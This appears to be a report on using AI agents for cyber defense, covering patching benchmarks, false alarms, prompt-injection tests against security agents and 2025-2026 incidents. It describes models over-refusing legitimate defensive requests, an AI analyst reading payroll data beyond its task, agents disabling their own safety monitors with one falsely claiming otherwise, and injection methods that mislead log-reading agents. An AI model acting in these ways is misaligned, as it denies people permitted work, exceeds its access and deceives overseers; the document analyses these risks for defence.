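Testers first check that a patch compiles, then that it blocks the known exploit and that the program still passes its existing tests. An agent can run these checks by itself. Stricter testers also try variants of the exploit and compare the program's output on harmless input with that of a correctly repaired copy. Experts can also read the code. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too laborious for large backlogs, and warns that a patch can pass every automatic check and still leave the flaw reachable by another route.

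To measure how much expert review changes the result, Zhang and colleagues gave the competition's flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to a simpler patching agent. Experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the other agent's, although all of these had passed the automatic checks. The top two finalists had lower error rates, at 16% and 21%. One rejected patch made an image library produce the wrong colors along edges. Another stopped a crash but introduced a memory leak.

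Those agents used models from 2025. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested 11 newer combinations of agent and model on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code, so that an agent couldn't simply repeat a fix it had seen in training. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches had closely matched the developers' own. The best performer, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, had these success rates:

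| Standard | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| Stops the known exploit | 97.2% |
| Also stops variants of the exploit | 81.7% |
| Also preserves the program's normal behavior | 59.2% |
| Also survives expert review | About 55% |

The last row is an estimate based on Shen and colleagues' finding that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed their tests left the underlying fault partly unfixed. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased the 59.2% only to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed on 67 of the 213 flaws.

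The most common mistake was to treat the symptom rather than the cause. In one example from the older benchmark, a program crashed because the compiler for the Ruby language packed a function's inputs incorrectly. The agent added a check where the crash happened, which stopped the reported crash. But the compiler still packed inputs incorrectly, so similar code could still crash and other code could silently produce wrong answers.

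If Codex had deployed every patch that stopped the known exploit, it would have deployed about 207. Of these, 126 passed all the automatic tests, 33 failed to block variants of the attack, and 48 fixed the flaw but changed how the program handled ordinary input. A partial patch is often better than none, although staff may wrongly assume the flaw is fixed. Patches that change ordinary behavior are a stronger reason to require human approval, because the firm might be safer with a temporary safeguard than with a broken program.

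An agent could catch some of the 48 by running the program's existing tests before deployment. However, 18 failed only when Shen and colleagues compared the program's output with that of a correctly patched version, which nobody has when a flaw is new. An agent could instead compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, but a correct patch is sometimes supposed to change the output.

### Other results on real flaws

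Success rates in other recent tests range from 26% to 84%, largely because researchers chose different flaws and standards. *PatchEval* (2025), a benchmark its maintainers revised in July 2026, lists Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol as fixing 193 of 230 flaws, or 84%. Automatic tests can underrate agents as well as overrate them. Before the revision, some of *PatchEval*'s tests accepted only one particular fix and rejected others that worked. giovannigatti (2026) tried five models on 20 flaws in Python software and had to correct five tests with the same fault. The corrections raised each model's score by three to seven percentage points, but the best model still fixed only half the flaws.

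The lowest success rate comes from *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), in which the password-manager company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six newly disclosed flaws in software such as Linux and Chrome. Of 6,080 patches, 26% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20% fixed it but changed the program's behavior, and 54% left it open, introduced a new flaw or did both. The 26% figure is not a good estimate for ordinary flaws, because each of the six needed changes in several places and results varied widely among them.

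1Password deliberately included mistakes about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it in some of its prompts. With correct guidance, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. An agent working alone has nobody to correct a wrong diagnosis, whether it came from a bug report or the agent's own analysis.

A second agent can find such errors without a person by attacking each patch. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 101 real flaws. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a new exploit after the patch had blocked its first one, and the patching agent then had to block both. The final patches stopped 85% of attacks that neither agent had seen, compared with 78% for patches that Claude Code wrote without an opponent. The extra testing requires more computing, but it runs in a container and so needs no access to working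 machines.

These figures may soon be out of date. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) listed 22.3% as the best patching result on the SEC-bench benchmark. By September, Shen and colleagues had measured 97.3%. SEC-bench tests patches only against the known exploit, and models may have memorized some of its fixes, so the rise overstates how much patching has improved. But the published patching results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the Zero Energy test, so a similar jump in patching is plausible.

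### The record of human patches

Patches written by people also fail. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that about 7% of fixes left the flaw partly open and about 5% broke something else. Some did both, so their data imply that roughly 11% had at least one problem. The median time to correction was 181.5 days for incomplete fixes and 33 days for those that broke something else.

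The best agent in PatchBench failed on about 40% of flaws, but that rate isn't directly comparable with Li and Paxson's rate for human patches. Li and Paxson could count a human patch as faulty only if someone later corrected it and mentioned the original fix. They also extrapolated from a sample of 50 flaws. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, attacked every patch. They had also already discarded flaws whose official fix missed the cause, so the human patches they used as a reference had been selected to be correct.

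Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a flawed patch, written by humans, that a stricter test would have caught. In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, tried to stop archives from writing files outside a chosen folder. Their patch checked only that a file's path began with the folder's path, so an archive meant for a folder called "target" could still write to a neighboring folder called "target_EVIL". The developers fixed the flaw more than nine years later.

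Human and AI mistakes can have the same causes. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) finds that developers fixed flaws only partly because a crash misled them about the cause or because they overlooked similar code elsewhere. A person's approval therefore doesn't prove that a patch works. In a fair comparison, people and agents would patch the same new flaws with the same time for review, and testers would then attack both sets of patches.

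### False alarms and missed attacks

An agent that monitors a network faces a different problem because almost everything it examines is harmless. Suppose a company records 100,000 harmless events a day and ten that belong to real attacks. If the agent wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events and acts on every flag, it takes 1,000 wrong actions a day. Even if it also flags all ten attack events, only about 1% of its actions respond to a real attack.

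| Accuracy on harmless events | Wrong actions per day | Share of actions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 50% |
| 99.9999% | 0.1 | 99% |

Microsoft's 99% figure for containment corresponds to the last row. To match it, the agent in this example could make only one mistake in every million harmless events, or one every ten days. Overall accuracy can be even more misleading, because an agent that never acted would be correct on 99.99% of all events but miss every attack.

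False alarms also determine how practical human approval is. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each proposed action, the agent in the first row creates 84 hours of review a day, enough work for more than ten people. The agent in the third row proposes only 20 actions, which one analyst could check in under two hours. An agent accurate enough to trust alone would therefore give its supervisors little to review. The remaining argument for letting it act alone would be the delay in reaching a person, especially at night.

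The harm from an agent's mistakes depends on which machines it isolates as well as how many mistakes it makes. Losing a laptop for half an hour may delay one employee's work, but losing a payment server for that long can stop a company's sales. Mistakes may also happen together. If a routine software update resembles malware, the agent could isolate every machine that installs it on the same morning, and its average error rate would not show this risk.

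Results on patching are weak evidence of how well an agent would make these decisions. Shahriar and colleagues report that security research on agents relies much more on text and code than on recordings of network traffic. The Zero Energy runs don't help either, since nobody was defending that network. A useful test would mix attacks with employees' normal work on a simulated network and count the attacks the agent missed, the harmless machines it disconnected and the hours of work lost. Giving the same incidents to analysts with and without the agent would show whether a human supervisor prevents enough of these mistakes to justify the delay.

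### When a model refuses to help

An agent can also fail because its model mistakes defense for an attack. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, and the rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
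| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These rates include both outright refusals and vague answers that avoided practical detail. Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests. They refused 21.8% of requests in which users said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests that didn't mention it. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such statements because attackers also make them. When the researchers removed the claims of permission from the same requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

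All three models in the study date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The PatchBench results show that newer models seldom refuse to patch code. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the known exploit for 97.2% of flaws, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 97.7%. A refusal would have left the exploit working, so each agent refused at most about 3% of its tasks. These results don't show whether the same models would analyze malware or harden a live system, the two tasks that older models refused most often.

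1Password ran its tests through OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for vetted security users. An organization without such access might get more refusals from the same models.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals are worse for autonomous agents, which can't rephrase a request and may fail without telling anyone. They tested single requests, not agents, and a well-designed agent could try again, switch to another model or call a person. But a customer would have to test whether the agent does so before relying on it overnight, since a refusal during an attack could leave a machine only partly secured.

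### Old software and live systems

The patching tests use software that researchers can rebuild and run in isolation. Many organizations also depend on programs whose source code they don't have or that run only on old equipment. Even when the code is available, a patch written for the current version may not fit an older one.

*Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) tests tools that adapt patches to other versions of the same software. Only 45 of 179 candidates qualified for a full test, because each needed a program that could be built, a working exploit and a usable developer test. One tool, PortGPT, produced patches that blocked the exploit and passed the developer's test in 36 of the 45 cases. Its success rate may well be lower on neglected software that has no tests.

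None of the patching experiments installs a patch on a system that people are using, so they could miss failures that appear only in use. For example, a retailer's stock system might read a file that its online shop writes every night, through a connection nobody has documented. A patch that changed the file's format could pass all the shop's tests and still leave the warehouse without orders. Another patch might slow each purchase by a fraction of a second, which would be harmless in a test container but could overload the checkout page on a busy day. The experiments also leave out attackers who try to hijack the agent.

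Installing a patch often takes longer than writing it. Organizations mostly install fixes their suppliers have already written, and in Verizon's data the median patch took 43 days. An agent that writes a patch in 45 minutes can help a software maker or a company with its own programs, but it does little for a hospital that has had the supplier's patch for a month and is afraid to restart its servers. To justify letting an agent deploy patches there, a test would have to measure whether the agent can choose a safe time, notice that something has stopped working, and restore the old version before patients are affected.

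## Tests of manipulation and human supervision

The patching tests don't include attackers who try to hijack the agent, although a security agent constantly reads logs, emails and code that attackers have written. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out that attackers need no extra step to reach an agent that reads logs, because the server records every request they send. One request can carry both the attack and text meant to mislead the agent that investigates it.

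### Misleading an agent that only advises

Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, artificial logs with misleading text added to the records of attacks. They asked the model to label each record, summarize it or recommend a response. The model had no tools, so it could give bad advice but not act on it. The researchers tested four kinds of misleading text against four setups: no protection, tags that mark log data as untrusted, tags plus a filter for suspicious phrases, and tags plus a fixed set of answers. Each of the 48 combinations of task, text and setup included 120 attacks.

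The average success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages understate the danger because an attacker would choose the kind of text that works best. The table gives the success rate of the most effective kind for each task.

| Task | No protection | Best of the four setups |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling an attack as harmful or harmless | 68% | 17% |
| Summarizing it | 96% | 35% |
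| Recommending a response | 39% | 20% |

A different setup worked best for each task, so a customer could not simply choose one protection for all three. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labeled harmless, although a simulator that Pandey and Bhujang had built from older research predicted that they would succeed 92% of the time. Newer models may well resist the other kinds of text too.

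The summaries matter most for human supervision, because an analyst who relies on a faulty one to approve or reject an action would be misled along with the agent. The misled model usually left the attack out of its summary or played it down. It seldom called an attack harmless outright, so a check that looked only for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly every failure.

Hiding an intrusion is harder than these rates suggest. If five log entries each reveal it, the attacker has to mislead the agent about all five. With a 17% chance of success on each entry, the attacker would manage this about once in 7,000 intrusions if the agent's errors were independent, though text that works on one entry will often work on the next. By contrast, an attacker who wants the agent to lock out the company's own staff needs to mislead it only once.

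### Agents that can cut off machines

An agent can lock out staff only if it has write access. Attackers planted prompts in AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025, but those tools could only read data, according to OODA Loop's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*. In a simulation, *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested agents that could search logs and read emails and alerts, but also isolate machines, block internet domains and reset user accounts. In each episode, the agent had 15 steps to respond as an attacker moved from a phishing email toward stealing data. Every scenario included text designed to manipulate the agent.

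Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. The fourth column below follows from the two before it.

| Model | Episodes in which it contained anything | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share of episodes with containment that included a wrong one | Episodes in which the most effective kind of injection worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 15% |
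| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 20% |

Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated, meaning it showed some restraint. It waited until step 10.6 on average before containing anything, while GPT-5.2 acted at step 4.1. But when Sonnet acted, it was about as likely as DeepSeek or Gemini to contain something harmless. Its lower error rate comes mostly from episodes in which it contained nothing, and the scoring did not penalize it for letting the attacker continue in those episodes.

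All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against harmless targets, and roughly 30% of their containment actions were mistakes. Microsoft reports an error rate of about 1% for its attack disruption feature. The conditions were very different, since Microsoft measured a system with a fixed set of responses on ordinary customer data.

Injections explain only some of the errors. Barnes counted an injection as successful when the agent's command included a detail that appeared only in the planted text. No kind of planted text succeeded in more than a quarter of episodes. Overeager agents probably caused many of the other mistakes. The agent took more than 45% of containment actions without first looking up trustworthy evidence about the target. Running the same scenarios without the planted text would show how much of the problem comes from manipulation.

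### Attacks that stay out of sight

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. The models acted as agents doing general office and programming work. Depending on the scenario, they could use business software, run commands and change code, or operate a web page. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

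The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike many real attackers, the participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. However, each attack had only one turn to work, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's replies within a conversation.

Hidden attacks are a particular problem for supervisors. Most agents keep a record of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. A supervisor who read only the agent's final report would have had little chance of noticing the successful attacks.

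A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. In an earlier test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that the model resists some attacks however often they are repeated.

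### Whether better models can solve the problem

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by telling the database which part of a query is data. A language model has no such division between commands and data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

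David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers. Developers can reduce the chance of this and limit the damage. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

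Results from 2026 are the best evidence against this pessimism. The same article reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's protections in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports tests using a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Attackers who could try 15 of them succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against the strongest model from another company. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes one of Anthropic's product leaders as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

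In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed by the user but 3.77% of those hidden in material it read, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The higher rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads logs.

Attackers who adapt do far better than a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic also had Gray Swan run an automated attacker that had practiced on the same 40 coding scenarios it would face in the test, with 200 attempts at each:

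| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts that succeeded with Anthropic's injection detectors on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Even with the detectors on, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. Anthropic describes the test as much easier for attackers than real conditions, where they don't know the target's setup and repeated attempts may give them away. Intruders facing a defensive agent may still have one advantage that attackers had in the test, because they can often tell whether an attempt worked by whether the agent cuts off their connection.

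Every successful attack went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's system passes requests that a safety filter judges to be about hacking. The filter diverted about 64% of requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 directly, and none of the attacks in them worked. This is encouraging, although the attacks that passed the filter may have been weaker than those it diverted.

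The diversion is a particular problem for network defense because security agents routinely process malware and exploits, so the filter could often send their work to the model that is easier to manipulate. Anthropic plans to relax its hacking filters for vetted security organizations, which could let them use the stronger model throughout. A customer would need to test the whole product on realistic security data, since a score for the model alone could be very misleading.

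### Separating data from commands

David C recommends putting more trust in ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and cites a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. For example, a model with no tools could read the logs and fill in a form naming a machine and a type of attack. An ordinary program would then check the form against a fixed list of permitted responses. Text in the logs could not make this system create an administrator account, because no entry on the form leads to that action.

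The untrusted text could still make the model fill in the wrong machine. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, restricting the model to fixed answers prevented it from writing anything unexpected, but it still labeled 33% of attacks harmless when given the most effective text. Separation therefore works well when the right action doesn't depend on the untrusted text, but containment usually depends on it, since the logs are the evidence that a machine has been compromised.

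Under a stricter rule, which David C credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. An anonymous website visitor has no power over the company's network, so an agent that had read the visitor's requests could not isolate any machine, and something other than the model would have to authorize the action.

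Technical protections also take time. Shahriar and colleagues find that stronger protections consistently slow agents down and make them process more text. They also find that no protection is strong in every important respect. For containment, a few seconds of checking would be a short delay compared with waiting for a person.

### What human approval catches

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person notices bad requests. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions without checking them properly, can prevent this. So can approval fatigue, which sets in as requests pile up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

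Most of the data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* presents that figure as a sign that the safeguard isn't working. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably safe.

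Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software website, reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue explains why the share of commands reviewers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why people who had just started missed 83%. They may have trusted the agent too much, hurried, or not understood the commands. More breaks would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. Adding these reviewers to the classifier would not help much either. If they caught 13.6% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the share stopped would rise from 89% to 90.5%.

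Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic approval the default. It reports that business customers who use automatic approval ship about 25% more code changes, so the company benefits commercially from the conclusion that people are poor reviewers. The results may also overstate the problem for security teams, because analysts are trained to be suspicious and a request to disconnect the payroll server stands out more than one command among hundreds.

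People may review more carefully when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests. Another explanation is that users often reject plans over taste rather than safety. Approving a plan also doesn't protect against manipulative text that the agent reads afterward, unless software restricts the agent to the plan.

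### Forty-eight seconds per request

If an agent makes 600 requests during an eight-hour shift, a single reviewer who takes no breaks has 48 seconds for each. That may be enough time to recognize a familiar server name but not to check the agent's account against the original logs.

If six of the 600 requests are harmful and arrive evenly through the shift, nearly all of them come after the first 50 requests. At the rates from Anthropic's test, the reviewer would stop about one harmful request every three shifts. Every request would still have to wait for approval.

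Spending more time on each request requires more reviewers or causes longer delays. The last column of the table was worked out assuming that an attack leads the agent to make ten requests at once and that one reviewer handles them in turn.

| Time per request | Reviewers needed for 600 requests a shift | Time until one reviewer finishes ten requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
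| 48 seconds | 1 | 8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 7 | 50 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 19 | 2 hours 30 minutes |

CrowdStrike reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes for 2025. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of ten requests would have finished only five by then, and the intruder might already have reached another machine. Reviewing that slowly gives up the speed that justified using the agent. At ten seconds per request, the reviewer would finish in time but might check almost nothing, and the approval would then add little protection.

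A company can ease the conflict by paying for more reviewers. If each request takes five minutes to review, seven reviewers working in parallel would get through the ten requests in ten minutes. But a company that could keep seven analysts on every shift would need the agent less, and most buyers of outside monitoring are trying to avoid that expense. The conflict is also much weaker for patching, where a reviewer usually has days.

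### Approving only irreversible actions

A common reply is that only irreversible actions should need human approval. If 5% of the 600 requests were for such actions, the reviewer would have only 30 to check, with 16 minutes for each. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar approach at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, where an engineer built a tool that sent only sensitive actions to a person.

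A rule requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would leave many dangerous actions unchecked. Isolating a server and disabling an account are both reversible, so an agent could lock out a hospital's whole workforce without asking anyone. Closing an alert is also reversible, but reopening it helps only if staff discover the mistake before the intruder has finished.

Reversible actions can also lead to irreversible harm. If an agent gives an attacker's account extra permissions, an administrator can remove them later but cannot take back data the attacker has already copied. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested agents in 20 scenarios and found that they resisted injected instructions to delete files or databases more reliably than instructions to send email or change permissions. A rule that required human approval for deletions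 but not for permission changes would therefore add a check where the agents were already more resistant. Because the test covered only 20 scenarios, this pattern may not hold for other models.

Someone must also decide which actions count as irreversible. If the agent decides, text that misleads it about an attack could also mislead it about whether an action can be undone. A fixed list in ordinary software avoids that problem, but the same command can have very different effects on different machines. Restarting a compromised server can destroy forensic evidence, for example, while restarting a test machine is trivial.

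Reversibility is therefore too narrow a test. It also matters how many machines an action affects, how important each one is, and how much harm is done before anyone can reverse it. The Nuro engineer dropped the homemade tool once Anthropic's automatic mode became available and now uses that mode for all coding, but still checks the agent's code reviews before they go to other teams. A security team could similarly let its agent isolate a single laptop without asking, but require approval before it acts on a shared server or a customer's system. The reviewer would need to see the original evidence as well as the agent's summary, and someone with authority to decide would have to be on duty at night.

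## Incident reports from 2025 and 2026

Incident reports describe failures in ordinary use, unlike controlled tests, in which researchers choose the agent and the attack. The failures of 2025 and 2026 that matter most for AI defenders usually happened because somebody installed changes too quickly, an agent went beyond its task, or an attacker took over a trusted tool. Several of the best-known cases involve no AI defender, and some involve no AI agent.

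### Outages during a rush of patches

Over six days in November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures at every US airport, customers of several large banks had trouble with online banking, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that operators canceled about 12,462 flights after the FAA's order. The FAA says the order did not directly cause all of the cancellations.

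Many people suspected an attack. On November 17, one Fortune headline compared the outages to a DDoS attack, in which attackers flood a network with traffic, and another blamed "rogue AI". A day later in the same magazine, *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) attributed the outages to faulty patches that had broken working systems, as AI models were finding flaws faster than companies could safely fix them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked such patches to the NSA outage and the bank outages.

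Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that bank executives and the NSA gave members of Congress a similar account. The report relies on three unnamed people who told The Washington Sun about private talks.

US officials rejected the idea of a coordinated attack. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who attributed the "separate service outages" to maintenance and technical changes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin put his certainty that this was not a cyberattack at 98%, as Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, reports. The explanations for the individual outages also leave little room for rogue AI:

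| Organization | What failed | Explanation so far | Link to a rushed security patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, Teams and other services | A defect in a July update, extra traffic and missing server capacity | None |
| FAA | Communications between air traffic control centers | New network equipment flooded an older system with data | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with delays at other banks | A "software bug" | Possible, since a patch can introduce a bug |
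| NSA | Classified internal network | Routine maintenance, according to the agency | Warner's office says there was one |
| Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update | Unknown |

Microsoft's outage is the best documented. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on the company's preliminary report, Microsoft updated the servers that direct traffic to its online services in July to fix an earlier problem. The update does not appear to have been rushed, since Microsoft released it gradually over several weeks. The servers then ran without trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests had missed the bug that later caused the outage because they used older, weaker hardware on which it was less likely to appear.

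In November, a fault in Teams sent extra traffic to those servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service for another reason. Some servers froze, and Microsoft's traffic system automatically redirected their users to healthy ones, which became overloaded and froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. Redirecting users away from one broken server is sensible, but doing it for thousands at once spread the failure. An autonomous defender that isolated machines one by one could make the same kind of mistake, because each isolation might look reasonable by itself.

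The evidence that patches caused the outages is stronger for the banks. Bank of America CEO Brian Moynihan blamed "real-time AI cybersecurity patching" for recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). A source at a major bank also described a rush to deal with a wave of patches (The Straits Times, 2026, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*). Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. But Moynihan runs only one of the affected banks, and Chase has not said whether its bug came from a patch.

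### Who installed the patches

The available evidence suggests that "AI patching" meant people installing patches for flaws that AI had found, rather than AI agents installing the patches themselves. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. A bank that let agents deploy its patches would presumably need fewer people. The security experts she interviewed also describe overworked staff, and none of the explanations in the table involves an agent deploying a patch by itself.

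The outages are therefore evidence about the danger of speed, not about autonomous defenders. They also suggest that human approval gives limited protection when there are too many patches to check. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects. Forlini adds that it is unclear what information the AI tools gave these people, or whether it overstated how urgent the flaws were.

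Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a company that sells automated attack testing, told The Straits Times that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without the full cycle of testing. An AI agent could help by running more tests in the time available. If it only replaced the person who approves patches and installed them sooner, the tests would still be missing and there would probably be more outages.

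Some of the hurry to patch may also be unnecessary. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 published flaws in 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, about 1.4%. A bank that ranked flaws well could test most of its patches at an ordinary pace.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the surge in newly found flaws to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems in their code. If he is right, temporary contractors suit the problem better than an agent with standing access, which would keep its permissions after the surge ended. His forecast assumes that companies won't add new flaws as fast as they remove old ones, although AI now helps them write much more code.

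It also isn't certain that patches caused an unusual number of outages. Large organizations have outages in ordinary months, and several close together attract attention even if their causes are unrelated. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained what happened. A better test would compare how many updates the banks installed, and how many of those updates failed, before and after AI began finding large numbers of flaws.

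### An AI analyst and the payroll records

Patel describes an incident at a large financial firm that had given its security operations center an "AI analyst" to search logs, summarize alerts, draft tickets and suggest responses. While investigating a phishing email, the agent searched human resources and payroll data to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved this use of the data, and the firm learned of it only through an audit.

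The agent had vague instructions and an account that could read far more than it needed. No attacker was involved. Requiring human approval for every change would not have helped, because the search didn't change any system. The firm could have prevented the search by denying the account access to payroll records.

Patel doesn't name the firm, say how many records the agent read or report whether anyone was harmed, so outsiders can't check the story. It is still plausible, because investigators often have reasons to look up an employee's job or manager. But an agent using an account with broad access has to judge where a legitimate search ends.

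### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more serious case of agents exceeding their authority, though these agents were not defenders. Two agents doing internal coding work disabled or weakened the systems that monitored them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One of them then told the programmer that it had left its monitor in place.

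OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the incidents and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to avoid monitoring. It had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not class the incidents among its most severe.

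The coding agents could evidently change settings or code that their own supervision depended on. A defender with write access might have the same power because its job can include adjusting security software. Its supervisors would then find it harder to tell a legitimate change from a dangerous one. The false denial also matters for human approval, because a supervisor who trusted it would have believed that the monitor was still running.

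### Cyera's collection of cases

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases in which agents caused damage at businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. Both work for Cyera, a data security company, and their article recommends the kind of controls such companies sell.

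They divide the cases as follows:

| Kind of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services or physical operations | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records or test results | 23 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

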